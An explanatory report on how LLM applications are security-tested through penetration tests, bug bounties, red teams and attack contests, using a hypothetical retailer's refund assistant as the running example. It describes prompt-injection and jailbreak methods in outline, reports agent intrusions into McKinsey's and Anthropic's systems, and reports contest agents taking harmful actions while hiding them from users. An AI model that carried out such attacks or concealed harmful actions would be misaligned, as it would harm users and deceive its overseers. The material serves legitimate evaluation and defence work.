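The rule for when testers must stop also affects what a test can establish. If the retailer's testers must stop as soon as the assistant requests an improper refund, they cannot tell whether the payment service would have rejected it. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, advises customers to let testers show the full impact of a flaw within the agreed scope.

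In a black-box test, the testers have only the access a customer has; a white-box test adds the source code, system prompt and tool definitions. A black-box test imitates an outsider more closely, but the testers spend part of their time working out what they could have read in a document. With the source code, they don't need to get the model to call a refund function, for example, to see that it accepts any card number.

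Finally, the retailer has to provide a system to test. Most of the work will probably happen on a copy of the assistant connected to a dummy payment service, to avoid paying out real refunds. Testers will report refunds that the real service would have blocked if the dummy approves everything, and miss refunds that it would have paid if the dummy rejects everything. OWASP AI Exchange recommends confirming that each control works in normal use before attacking it. Otherwise, testers cannot tell whether a control failed under attack or never worked.

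### Days of work

Published engagements vary widely in size. Tagwercher Web Application Security's *Sample report* (2026) describes a three-day review of an AI sales assistant that excluded the rest of the web application, the infrastructure and the source code. A vendor's offer, *LLM Penetration Testing*, allows five days for one application with one interface. NCC Group spent 115 person-days on WhatsApp's message summaries, with separate teams for cryptography, hardware and AI.

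Trail of Bits also audited the WhatsApp system before launch. *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports several flaws that broke the feature's privacy promises, all of which Meta has patched. According to CyberInsider's *WhatsApp Private Inference pre-launch audit uncovered critical flaws* (2026), six consultants worked for several weeks and found 28 issues, eight of them high-severity. heise online's *Writing Help* counts 21 issues in NCC Group's report, so Trail of Bits found at least seven that NCC Group did not list. The two firms may have had different scopes or counted differently, but the gap is a reason to doubt that five days would be enough to find every flaw in a smaller product.

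### Checklist and manual attack

Most testers combine a checklist with free exploration. HackerOne's current checklist has 12 domains and 89 test cases, each with 8 to 15 points to validate, or 712 to 1,335 points in all. One person working five eight-hour days would have about two to three and a half minutes for each point. This calculation doesn't describe HackerOne's service, which uses a team and sets the hours for each customer, but it shows how little readers can tell about the depth of a test from a ticked category. OWASP AI Exchange asks testers to state which layers of the system they tested, how deeply and with how many attacks, and to report untested categories as findings.

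Testers adapt manual attacks to the product. Kroll's *Uncovering LLM Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes a retailer whose application let customers photograph a receipt, checked it with AI and paid the refund automatically, sending doubtful cases to a person. Kroll's testers laid text over the image of an invoice, and the application approved the refund immediately, without human review. A tester who worked only through a chat window would have missed this. Kroll carried out more than 100 assessments of products with generative AI in 2025 and says it often found prompt injection, but it gives no rate, and it chose which cases to publish.

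A test restricted to the AI feature can also miss the easiest way in. According to the consulting firm Milliman, an autonomous AI agent broke into Lilli, McKinsey's internal AI platform, in under two hours in February 2026. It extracted 46.5 million chat messages and 95 system prompts. The agent used SQL injection, a decades-old technique that hides database commands in a text field, and the platform had 22 access points that required no login. If the scope had excluded the rest of the web application, as Tagwercher's did, testers could have examined the chatbot thoroughly without ever trying those access points.

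### Flaws that penetration tests establish well

Penetration tests provide their firmest evidence when everyone agrees beforehand what counts as a failure and a tester can demonstrate it once. Four kinds of flaw meet both conditions at the retailer:

- **Broken access control.** A tester logged in as a customer opens a function meant for staff. The retailer's own permission rules settle whether that is a failure.
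- **Leakage between accounts.** A tester logged in as one customer receives another's address. OWASP AI Exchange recommends querying the retrieval system directly with different users' credentials.
- **Unsafe tool calls.** The payment log shows a refund to a card that did not pay for the order. Nobody has to interpret the conversation.
- **Unsafe handling of output.** The assistant's reply contains code that the customer's browser then runs. In a variant on HackerOne's checklist, the reply contains an image link. An attacker can arrange for the link's address to include private data, which the browser sends to the attacker's server when it loads the image.

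In each case, a record, a log or a browser shows what happened, and another person can repeat the steps. Repeating them takes longer because the model's responses vary, but the failure can still be confirmed objectively.

Bias and inaccuracy are harder because the parties may disagree about what counts as a failure. Synack sells a separate audit for them. In one of its examples, a chatbot agrees that the United States is being "tough" on China over tariffs but declines to say whether the tariffs are "too tough". Synack calls this biased, but another reader might see a factual answer followed by reasonable caution. HackerOne assigns bias and harmful output to its red-teaming service, although its penetration-test checklist now includes some checks for them.

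The owner's tolerance for risk affects security findings too. Kroll tested a telephone assistant that identified callers by asking about their past transactions and could then reset their passwords. A successful prompt injection could have exposed the answers to those questions as well as the account. The client accepted the design because its human call centre had long used the same procedure. OWASP AI Exchange tells testers to exclude, before the test, any attacks whose consequences the owner would accept. This saves time, but a buyer who reads that an application "passed" needs to know which attacks the owner had already decided to accept.

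### What the report leaves out

The retailer receives a report at the end of the test. HackerOne's report contains verified findings with severity ratings, steps to reproduce them, advice on fixing them and a mapping to compliance frameworks. TrustedSec's *Large Language Model (LLM) Assessment* adds recommendations on root causes, because TrustedSec reasons that fixing only the individual findings leaves their source in place.

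A list of findings is good evidence that certain attacks can succeed, but much weaker evidence about which attacks fail, unless the testers also record what they tried. Tagwercher's sample report contains three critical findings, two high-severity ones and none below that, but the engagement had a severity floor, so the testers did not report lesser flaws. A reader who missed the floor might conclude that the product had no medium-severity flaws.

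### What OWASP counts as good and poor service

OWASP's *Vendor Evaluation Criteria for AI Red Teaming Providers & Tooling v1.0* (February 2026) helps buyers choose a tester by listing signs of good and poor service. According to Help Net Security's *Picking an AI red teaming vendor is getting harder*, good vendors run reproducible attacks over several turns and find new flaws by tailoring tests to the product. They can test systems that remember earlier sessions, have a person verify serious findings, and explain what a technical failure would mean for the business.

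Poor vendors pass off a stock library of jailbreaks as their own work, or promise one-click testing or complete coverage. Another warning sign is a vendor that reads only the model's text and ignores its tool calls. At the retailer, such a vendor might record that the assistant refused the refund when it had issued the refund through a tool call.

OWASP also warns against scores that a vendor cannot explain or reproduce. It prefers measures such as the share of attacks that bypass a filter or the rate of unsafe tool calls. Vendors should be able to contain destructive actions in a sandbox and keep logs detailed enough to replay an attack. They should also say how long they keep the customer's data and whether they send it to another company's model. Otherwise, the test itself might expose the retailer's order records.

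In *OWASP “Vendor Evaluation Criteria for AI Red Teaming Providers & Tooling v1.0”* (2026), the German testing firm usd observes that what OWASP calls red teaming is mostly what German-speaking buyers would call a penetration test. It argues that OWASP's division into simple and advanced systems is too coarse, because a "simple" chatbot may be able to trigger real actions. It also argues that the guide gives automated tools too much prominence and neglects the websites, interfaces and permissions around the model. The firm sells expert manual testing, so it has an interest in criticising automated tools. The other two criticisms are harder to dismiss, because the retailer's assistant is a chatbot that can move money and the attacker at McKinsey got in through the surrounding software.

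Nearly all of OWASP's signs concern how a vendor works. None is a detection rate measured on a positive control.

### How penetration testing compares with other methods

Researchers have compared penetration testing with other ways of finding flaws in ordinary software. In 2011 Austin and Williams applied four techniques to two medical-records systems. *A comparison of the efficiency and effectiveness of vulnerability discovery techniques* (Austin, Holmgreen and Williams, 2013) added a third system. *Do I really need all this work to find vulnerabilities?* (Elder, Zahan and colleagues, 2022) repeated the comparison on OpenMRS, an open-source medical-records system with almost four million lines of code.

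Two of the techniques are manual and work without source code. In systematic testing, the tester writes test cases from a security standard and follows them. In exploratory testing, the tester looks for flaws freely, guided by experience. The other two are automated. Scanners send malformed input to the running application, and static analysis searches the source code for risky patterns. Elder and colleagues removed duplicates by counting two reports as separate flaws only if a developer could fix them independently.

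| Technique | Effort in the OpenMRS study | Distinct flaws | More severe flaws | Flaws no other technique found | Flaws per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systematic manual testing | 131 written test cases | 37 | 32 | 11 | 0.69 |
| Exploratory manual testing | 62 students, three hours each | 185 | 165 | 157 | 2.22 |
| Automated scanning | Two tools | 23 | 17 | 13 | 0.55 |
| Static analysis | Two tools | 823 | 142 | 822 | 1.17 |

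The hourly rates come from student teams' own records of smaller exercises, so they can't be calculated from the totals. The techniques overlapped very little. Static analysis found 823 flaws, and the other three techniques together found only one of them. In total the study identified 1,033 flaws, 329 of them more severe. The true total is unknown and almost certainly higher, so exploratory testing found at most half of the more severe flaws, even with 186 hours, or more than 23 working days. Professionals would presumably find more per hour than the students, most of whom had little security experience, but a five-day black-box test would probably still miss a lot.

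The earlier studies had the opposite result for the two manual techniques. By Elder and colleagues' tally, systematic testing found 136 flaws across the three systems and exploratory testing found only 13. One reason is that Austin and colleagues assigned few people to exploration, with six people exploring one system for a combined 30 hours and one person exploring each of the others for about 15 hours. Another is that 58 of the 137 test cases on the systematic checklist dealt with logging, and 99 of the 136 flaws were logging failures. Elder and colleagues had only five test cases on logging and found three such flaws. What a systematic test finds depends heavily on which test cases it includes. In the newer study, systematic testing still found flaws in more of OWASP's ten categories for web applications, nine against seven for exploratory testing. A retailer therefore has reason to pay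 for both.

Counting rules can change the results just as much. The scanners used on OpenMRS produced 787 correct alerts for 23 distinct flaws. Austin and colleagues reported 710 flaws from a scanner on a single system and ranked automated scanning as the fastest technique, but Elder and colleagues suspect that the 710 were alerts, not distinct flaws. Two vendors' totals are likewise comparable only if both use the same counting rule. Only 265 of the 2,862 alerts from one OpenMRS tool were correct, which supports OWASP's insistence on human verification.

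Both research teams conclude that one technique is not enough. The studies cover four medical-records systems and had no independent list of the systems' flaws, so the exact proportions may not carry over to a shop. The limited overlap between techniques is a safer conclusion because it appeared in both studies.

No published study appears to compare these techniques side by side on an LLM application. Existing experiments mostly compare ways of attacking the model. The older results probably apply to the ordinary software around the retailer's model, such as the login and the refund tool. They are less useful for the model itself, because no line of source code determines whether it will follow an instruction hidden in an order's notes. A proper comparison would need to repeat each attack many times to reduce the effect of chance on the results.

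### When the result expires

*CISO Sprechstunde* (2024), a set of slides on security testing from the German university FAU, calls any penetration test a snapshot that cannot support statements about future security. This applies to all software, but the results for an LLM application can become outdated even if the retailer doesn't change its own code.

Suppose the testers planted instructions in order notes and the assistant ignored them all. A month later, the provider replaces the model with a newer version. Whether the assistant obeys planted instructions depends on the model's training, and the new version was trained differently. The same attacks may therefore produce different results, and some that failed before may now work. The clean test result describes the old assistant, which customers no longer use.

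A change to the prompt can have a similar effect. If the retailer adds a line telling the assistant to settle complaints quickly and generously, a story about a lost parcel may start to work. A new tool increases the harm an attack can do, even if the model is no easier to manipulate. Once the assistant can send email, an injection that used to produce only a strange reply might send out a customer's order history. The testers would have had no reason to treat that reply as serious.

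Results about ordinary code last longer. If the testers sent improper requests directly to the payment service and it rejected them all, that result still holds after the model is replaced, but expires when someone changes the payment code or opens another route to the service. The report is therefore more useful to the retailer if it separates findings about the model's behaviour from findings about the controls around it, and records the model version, prompt and tools used in the test.

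HackerOne's retest checks whether the retailer has fixed the flaws in the report. Tagwercher's sample report allows 30 days for a retest, which covers only critical and high findings. Neither retest includes a new search for flaws. OWASP's vendor criteria favour automated tests that run whenever developers change the product. The retailer could also run these tests when its provider announces a new model. They would detect a known flaw if it returned, but they would find a new one only if an old attack happened to trigger it.

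Attackers' methods also change, even when the product stays the same. HackerOne's latest checklist adds instructions hidden in images and audio, poisoned documents in retrieval systems, and attacks on the protocol that connects agents to tools. OWASP AI Exchange advises testers to update their attacks each time they repeat a test. If the retailer's last test predates those additions and its assistant now accepts photographs of damaged goods, the old report provides no evidence about the kind of attack that fooled Kroll's client.

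## Bug bounties: what outsiders are paid to find

A penetration test ends after a few days, but a bug bounty can stay open for years while the model, prompt and tools change. However, the retailer gives up control over who tests, what they try and how long they spend, so a lack of reports is hard to interpret.

### From submission to payment

Anthropic runs a public bug bounty on HackerOne, and its May 2026 rules show how the process works. Suppose the retailer adopts the same rules. A bounty hunter registers with a HackerOne email address and adds an identifying line to every request. The hunter finds that the assistant reveals another customer's address. The rules forbid attacks on other people's accounts, so the hunter demonstrates the flaw between two accounts of their own, goes no further than the proof requires and keeps none of the data. The hunter's report describes one flaw, with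 steps to reproduce it and a working demonstration.

Reviewers then triage each report, checking whether the flaw is in scope, reproducible and not already reported. Only the first reproducible report of a flaw earns a bounty, and several flaws with the same underlying cause earn only one. If a report leads only to a warning in the documentation, the hunter may get $100. Anthropic promises to acknowledge reports within three business days but sets no deadline for a fix.

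The hunter may not tell anyone else about the flaw until Anthropic agrees in writing. Anthropic says it supports researchers' right to publish and only wants to coordinate the timing. OpenAI (2025) adds some of the flaws outsiders report to the CVE list, a public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, but its policy covers technical security flaws. Duplicate and rejected reports usually leave no public record. The public therefore sees only some of what hunters found and none of their failed attempts.

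### Which harms earn a reward

The large AI companies mostly pay for flaws that let an attacker steal something or take unauthorized actions, and much less often for flaws that only produce bad text. OpenAI went furthest beyond ordinary security in March 2026, when it opened a public Safety Bug Bounty for abuse risks that don't count as security vulnerabilities (OpenAI, 2026). The program covers prompt injections that hijack a user's agent, harmful actions by OpenAI's own agents, and ways around account restrictions.

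Google set up a separate reward programme for AI flaws in October 2025, with a standard top reward of $20,000, or up to $30,000 including bonuses. Microsoft's bounty for its Copilot assistants offered up to $30,000 under its 2025 rules.

| Programme | Open to | Pays for | Does not pay for |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, security | The public | Security flaws in products such as ChatGPT and Codex | Safety issues that are not security flaws |
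| OpenAI, safety | The public | Hijacked agents, harmful agent actions, evasion of account controls | Jailbreaks without demonstrable harm |
| OpenAI, biology | Accepted applicants | Universal jailbreaks on biological threats | Other subjects |
| Anthropic, public | The public | Flaws in infrastructure and code | Jailbreaks, harmful content, false answers |
| Anthropic, model safety | Accepted applicants | Universal jailbreaks on biological threats | Jailbreaks that work only for particular questions |
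| Google, AI products (2025 rules) | The public | Unauthorised actions, theft of data | Jailbreaks, harmful content |
| Microsoft, Copilot (2025 rules) | The public | Security flaws in Copilot products | Injections that affect only the attacker, wrong or offensive answers |

The companies explain their exclusions differently. Anthropic describes its public bounty as a search for flaws in infrastructure and code, and asks people to email jailbreaks to a separate address. OpenAI objects to paying for trivial results, such as rude language or information that anyone could find with a search engine. Google argues that fixing a model's content takes long work on patterns across many reports, which fits badly with quick payments to individuals, so it directs such complaints to the feedback buttons in its products. Microsoft excludes injections that affect only the attacker, which in effect requires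 that an injection affect someone else.

Google gives the most interesting of these reasons, because it concedes that some harms show up only across many conversations. A hunter can prove with one payment log that the retailer's assistant sent a refund to the wrong card. But no single conversation can prove that the assistant is slightly less generous to customers who write poor English, so a programme that pays per flaw has nothing to pay for. OpenAI considers harms outside its list only if the report identifies "actionable, discrete remediation steps". Bounties therefore favour harms that engineers can fix one at a time.

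The size of the rewards also directs hunters' attention. *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that in November 2026 OpenAI more than quadrupled, on average, the midpoints of its reward ranges for medium, high and critical security flaws. A critical flaw in a core product now earns up to $30,000 before bonuses, and an exceptional one up to $172,000 with them. The safety programme pays at most $7,500, according to SecurityWeek's launch report, *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*. A hunter who is good at both security and safety work therefore has a reason to choose security, although the top security rewards are presumably much harder to earn.

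Bounty rules can also create opposite incentives for testing new products. Pogorelec reports that OpenAI will set aside bonus money for hunters who test newly launched features. Anthropic classes features released as a research preview or beta as "non-core" for their first month, which presumably means smaller rewards while the features are least tested. Other things being equal, an early lack of reports would therefore be weaker evidence that a new feature is secure at Anthropic than at OpenAI.

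### How often an attack must work

OpenAI's safety programme accepts a prompt injection against an agent only if the attack works at least half the time. This rule keeps reviewers from investigating flukes, but it also excludes attacks that could do a great deal of damage. A planted instruction that hijacks one agent in twenty falls far below the threshold, but it would hijack about fifty agents if a thousand people's agents read the page containing it.

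When an attack's success rate is near the threshold, whether the report qualifies depends largely on chance. If the true rate is exactly 50% and a reviewer tries the attack ten times, there is a 38% chance of fewer than five successes. Anthropic's public rules set no percentage but require steps detailed enough to reproduce the flaw. This requirement is easier to meet in that program because most flaws in infrastructure and code work every time.

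### Private campaigns for dangerous jailbreaks

The companies do pay for some jailbreaks, in programmes that hunters must apply to join. Both OpenAI and Anthropic concentrate on universal jailbreaks, which work across many questions, and on biological threats. In July, OpenAI (2026) made a temporary campaign permanent and doubled the reward for a universal jailbreak to $50,000. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* pays up to $35,000, depending on how detailed and accurate the extracted answers are.

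Anthropic runs its current bug bounty programme because jailbreaks could have worse consequences as models become more capable. Participants get a free copy of the latest model with its live filters and attack it using a set of harmful questions from Anthropic. Anthropic also wants to learn whether its monitoring detects the attacks. An earlier campaign, described in Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*, offered up to $25,000 for breaking a system that was not yet released.

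This design supports stronger conclusions than an open bounty because everyone attacks the same target with the same goal, and Anthropic knows whom it admitted. It could count how many people tried, how long they spent and how far they got. But participants sign a non-disclosure agreement that covers the questions, the filters, the identities of other participants and any jailbreak they find, even after Anthropic has fixed it. OpenAI's participants also sign one. There are good reasons not to publish instructions for getting help with a biological weapon, but it would be much safer to publish the number of participants and the hours they worked. Without those figures, an outsider cannot tell whether a filter withstood a hundred experts or three people trying for an afternoon.

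### What silence means

If the retailer's bounty has been open for a year and no one has reported an improper refund, how reassured should a buyer be? For a flaw to become public, someone must examine the right part of the product, find the flaw, report it, and have the report accepted and published. Suppose the chances of these steps, each given the one before, are 50%, 40%, 80% and 50%. Then the flaw becomes public with probability

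$$0.5 \times 0.4 \times 0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.08$$

If the product had the flaw, there would still be a 92% chance that no report of it was published. A product without the flaw would never have such a report, so the absence of one should lower a buyer's odds that the flaw exists by only 8%. The retailer also sees unpublished reports, so receiving none should lower its odds by more, but still only by 16%. These figures are invented. The chance of a report could be far higher for a famous product with large rewards, but almost nobody outside the company can estimate it.

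Hunters who find nothing don't usually file a report, so a company can't tell from its submissions whether ten people or ten thousand looked. The identifying line that Anthropic requires in each request would let it count the requests hunters sent and see which parts of the product they reached. If a company published such counts next to its findings, a lack of reports about a heavily attacked refund tool would be some evidence that the tool is hard to exploit.

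Duplicates contain useful information as well. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, and seeing how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. If one group of hunters finds $n_1$ flaws, another finds $n_2$, and $m$ flaws appear in both lists, the total is roughly

$$N \approx \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}$$

If two groups of hunters list 20 and 15 flaws, with 10 in common, the estimated total is 30, of which they have found 25. With only 2 in common, the estimated total is 150, and they have found 33. The method assumes that every flaw is equally easy to find and that the groups work independently. In practice, hunters all find the easy flaws, which raises the overlap and makes the estimate too low. The estimate is still better than a count of paid reports, but only the company can calculate it, because outsiders don't see the duplicates.

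A company can also close a report as a duplicate before it has fixed the problem. Anthropic warns bounty hunters that it is already working on a broad fix for bypasses of the permission prompt in Claude Code, its coding tool, and that it will probably close further reports as duplicates if the fix covers them. This is a reasonable way to limit spending, but an outsider who saw the number of paid reports fall might think the weakness was gone.

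Standard exclusions need care when a company applies them to an AI product. Anthropic's list of unpaid categories includes account takeovers and social engineering, both common exclusions in ordinary bounties. In the 2026 failure of Meta's support assistant, attackers achieved an account takeover by asking the assistant for it. If the retailer copied Anthropic's list, a hunter who found a similar flaw might reasonably conclude that it wasn't worth reporting.

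### Floods of AI-generated reports

A bounty works only if reviewers can keep up with the reports. Language models have made it easy to write a report that looks competent, but checking one still takes a person's time or a careful automated test. Anthropic reserves the right to close false or merely theoretical reports from scanners or AI as "Not Applicable". It doesn't ban the use of AI, but it requires hunters to validate each flaw themselves, which moves the work of checking back to them.

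In July 2026 GitHub changed who can take part in its bug bounty, splitting it into a public and a private programme after a flood of AI-generated reports, according to Hale (2026), in *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*. Google temporarily stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities through its open-source reward programme and is restructuring its rewards to favour complex memory-safety flaws, according to notices on SecurityWeek's *Artificial Intelligence* page. The volume of reports is a plausible reason for both of Google's changes, though Google may have had others.

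Many of the AI-generated reports are correct, but finding flaws has become faster than fixing them. Anthropic uses its models to search open-source software and has people review the results before it notifies the maintainers. By November 2, 2026, it had disclosed 5,087 vulnerabilities in 680 projects and knew of patches for 629, or about 12%. Some of the other disclosures are recent, and maintainers may have fixed some flaws without telling Anthropic.

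When automated agents search a product continuously, a lack of reports is better evidence than it was when a few hobbyists looked at weekends, at least for flaws that an agent can confirm by itself. But if a company closes its public channel or admits only selected hunters, reports may fall simply because fewer people can send them. A buyer comparing GitHub's figures from before and after July 2026 would need to know about the split before drawing any conclusion.

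### The dispute between Cathedral and Anthropic

In October 2026 the security startup Cathedral and Anthropic disagreed in public about what a bounty had authorised. Cathedral, which four former staff members of the US Department of Government Efficiency had founded a few months earlier, announced that its AI agents had found ways into Anthropic's internal systems in under 12 hours. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that the agents got in through ordinary third-party business software, without attacking the Claude model. Cathedral said the agents reached salary details, meeting transcripts and internal Slack messages about advanced models.

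Anthropic confirmed that the researchers accessed a "limited set" of its sales, personnel and IT systems. *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic* (Yildirim, 2026) reports that these systems held business contacts and some basic account records. Anthropic says the researchers did not reach customers' conversations, source code or model weights. It also says, in a statement quoted in *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026), that its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day.

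凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese news report based on the Washington Post's coverage, gives the fullest account of the dispute over conduct. Anthropic accuses Cathedral of exaggerating the national security implications, not fully following the bounty's rules and not disclosing everything it did inside the systems. Cathedral says it kept its access to data to the absolute minimum, in line with good research practice. Alex Stamos, security chief of the AI company Cognition, reviewed Cathedral's report at the Post's invitation. Stamos thought the researchers had found a significant problem and that Anthropic could have managed its outside software suppliers better, although many companies struggle with this.

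Two rules in Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, last updated in February 2025, are relevant to the case. The first excludes systems that a third party owns, operates or controls. Anthropic cannot give strangers permission to attack another company's servers, but the data in those systems and their connections to the rest of its network were Anthropic's. The second prohibits researchers from exploiting a flaw further than they need to prove it, and from accessing communications unless by accident. Whether Cathedral complied depends on how many messages and records its agents opened, and why. Chowdhary notes that no one has independently verified either side's account.

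Anthropic's confirmation establishes that outsiders could reach the systems, whoever is right about the rules. A breach of the bounty rules might affect whether Cathedral deserves payment or legal protection, but the flaw would be just as real, because a thief would have ignored the scope.

The figure of 12 hours is weaker evidence, because Anthropic says that Cathedral first spent several days trying and failing to break into Anthropic's own software. Both statements can be true if Cathedral counted the 12 hours from when its agents turned to the business software. Such failed effort normally goes unreported in bounties. Here it counts slightly in favour of Anthropic's own software, but we know about it only because Anthropic had a reason to mention it.

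Other companies have handled the scope problem differently. Microsoft expanded its bounty to cover third-party code in December 2025. A week after the Cathedral story broke, OpenAI announced that it would bring in Cathedral's researchers to test its defences alongside its own staff. That arrangement at least lets the two sides agree in advance on what the researchers may test.

### Proposals to protect outside researchers

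Cathedral could point to a public programme, but someone who discovers that a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice may find that no programme covers the problem, and may worry about being sued or banned for looking. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI flaw reporting is far less developed than reporting in software security. The paper proposes a standard form for flaw reports and agreed rules of conduct for researchers. It also calls on AI companies to open disclosure programmes that cover a broad range of flaws and promise not to take legal action against researchers who act in good faith, an arrangement known as a safe harbour. Finally, it recommends shared infrastructure that passes each report to every company it affects, because a jailbreak that works on one company's model often works on others.

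OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty broadens the usual scope by accepting reports of harms that aren't security vulnerabilities. Anthropic merged its disclosure programme into its paid bounty in May 2026, so researchers now have one place to report security flaws.

Anthropic's rules also contain a fairly narrow safe harbour. It protects research that follows the policy, and Anthropic alone decides whether a researcher acted in good faith. It covers legal action but does not mention account suspension, which can also end a project. Whether it protects people who jailbreak the model is unclear, because the policy puts model behaviour out of scope. Anthropic probably would not sue someone for using the email address it provides for jailbreak reports, but a cautious university lawyer might still want written confirmation.

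Companies have made the least progress in coordinating with each other. Anthropic asks anyone who finds a flaw in several AI services to report it separately to each company, and its public rules allow this. But the rules of its private jailbreak programme, read literally, require participants to get Anthropic's permission before warning a competitor that a jailbreak also works on the competitor's model.

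## Red-team exercises and attack competitions

The organiser of a red-team exercise or attack competition picks the target and the goal and can log every attempt, so failed attacks also provide evidence. A company that runs a bug bounty, by contrast, rarely learns how many people looked for flaws and found none. Red-teamers and competitors can also search more widely than penetration testers, because they may pursue harms that no contract listed. How to interpret the results depends mostly on how hard the attackers tried and what the organiser told them to look for.

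### An in-house red team at Microsoft

Microsoft set up its AI red team in 2018, and by October 2024 the team had completed more than 80 operations covering over 100 products. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) explains how the team works and draws eight lessons. The team starts from the damage a product could do and works backwards to the ways someone could cause it. Testers play both attackers and ordinary users who run into a failure by accident, such as someone in distress who asks a chatbot for advice. At the retailer, they might check what the assistant tells a customer who wants to cancel a dead relative's order.

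One lesson is that red teaming differs from safety benchmarking. A benchmark is a fixed set of test cases that anyone can run to compare models easily, but it measures only harms that its writers had already defined. A red team needs far more human work but can find harms that no dataset covers or that arise only in a particular product. For example, Microsoft's testers connected a language model to speech software to test whether the combination could conduct a spoken scam from start to finish, which a list of written prompts would not have shown. Later benchmarks can then include what a red team finds.

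The paper by Bullwinkel and colleagues is good evidence of what a red team can find, but not of how often it finds anything, because it presents five case studies from more than 80 operations and doesn't report how many attempts failed. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem, noting that testers who get a harmful response may not know how likely the prompt is to produce another, why it worked, or whether other people would call the response harmful. Conventional security flaws are usually easier to establish. In one video-processing product, the team found an outdated component that could have given an attacker access to internal resources, and an update fixed it.

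An in-house team may share its colleagues' assumptions about what is safe. OpenAI's engineers had dismissed two flaws affecting the company's agents as "useless" to an attacker because of existing safeguards, according to CyberScoop. During testing with NIST, researchers combined the flaws with a known way of hijacking agents. This could have let an attacker remotely control the computer systems the agent could reach in that session and impersonate the user on other websites where they were logged in.

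### Public contests

Contests bring in many more outsiders. Gray Swan runs an online arena where people compete for prize money by attacking AI models. From March 8 to April 6, 2025, it held a contest on attacking AI agents, with sponsors including the UK AI Security Institute, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The agents worked in simulated settings, and participants tried to make them break a stated rule, for example by disclosing another patient's medical records. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that participants repeatedly got every model to break such rules.

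*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a later, smaller contest that covered only indirect injections, in which the attacker plants text in something the agent will read.

| | 2025 contest | Successor (results published in March 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41, of which 37 counted in the final results |
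| Attempts | About 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Successes | More than 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Prize money | $171,800 | $40,000 |
| Published success rate | 12.7% of sessions | 0.5% to 8.5% of attempts, depending on the model |

The two published rates, 12.7% for the 2025 contest and 3.2% overall for its successor, have different denominators. The first divides successes by user sessions, and the second divides them by attempts. Comparing them directly could suggest that agents had become four times as secure, but the 2025 contest's rate per attempt was about 3.4%. The similar rates per attempt don't rule out improvement, because the models, scenarios and definition of success had all changed.

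The definition of success greatly affects the success rates in the successor contest. An attack usually counted only if the agent took a harmful action and its final reply gave the user no sign of it. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most vulnerable model, took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and about 53% of those attacks also met the criteria for the reply, which gives the published success rate of 8.5%. For Claude Opus 4.5, the least vulnerable, the figures are roughly 2% and 24%, which give 0.5%. A retailer loses the same amount on a bad refund whether or not the assistant's reply reveals it, so the rate of harmful actions is more relevant for refunds.

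Dziemian and colleagues describe their attack success rates as an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are to single-turn attacks. Participants could read the conversation leading up to the attack and knew which action they had to trigger, whereas a real attacker would often have to guess. But the bound applies only to the attacks the contest allowed, which excluded long exchanges with the agent. Most of the models also ran with extended reasoning switched off.

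The contest is better evidence of which models are more resistant to attack than of how often any of them would fail in use. It gave the models random names, so participants could not choose targets by reputation, and most models faced between 130 and 160 different attackers. The ranking stayed mostly stable throughout. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, recommends such comparisons to people choosing a model. It also describes contests as useful because people keep inventing new attacks after models become resistant to the published ones.

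The number of successes is a less reliable measure of how many separate weaknesses there are. The organisers removed exact duplicates but counted an attack again if a few words had changed. One group of 63 nearly identical successful attacks worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. Four participants each contributed an entire group of such attacks. Zorz (2026) warns in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that a larger collection of attacks can be one attack repeated many times, and reports that training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack. A company that wants to fix its product therefore needs to know how many different kinds of attack the testers found.

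Attackers kept succeeding at a roughly constant rate until the successor contest ended, so they hadn't run out of attacks that worked. When the organisers later reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on all the models, those that had broken Claude Opus 4.5 worked on each of the other models 44% to 81% of the time. Attacks that had broken the weakest models rarely worked on the strongest. A retailer that uses a weaker model is therefore also at risk from attacks developed against a stronger one.

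Contest results also depend on the supply of skilled attackers. In October 2026 Gray Swan relaunched its arena with a $300,000 contest on indirect prompt injections, sponsored by Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports the Gray Swan chief executive's view that fewer people are now both able and willing to attack frontier models. When the arena opened in 2024, clever participants could usually break even the best-defended chatbots within about a day, and the top performer was a lawyer. Attacking agents takes more technical skill. Fewer successful attacks in a later contest could therefore mean that the models had improved, that fewer skilled attackers had taken part, or both.

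Contests on the public arena use models with their normal safeguards. Gray Swan also runs private arenas for AI companies, where vetted participants sign non-disclosure agreements and test models that sometimes have their safeguards removed. Results from the two kinds of arena are not interchangeable, because a private arena may measure the model alone, while the public one measures the model together with its safeguards.

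Some public exercises recruit for variety rather than skill. According to *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025), 457 people enrolled in an exercise that NIST and the non-profit Humane Intelligence opened in autumn 2024 to any US resident aged 18 or over. Participants tried to get harmful food advice from a meal planner, factual errors from a travel adviser and spoilers from a film guide. In a separate exercise with Singapore's government, participants looked for cultural bias across nine countries and languages.

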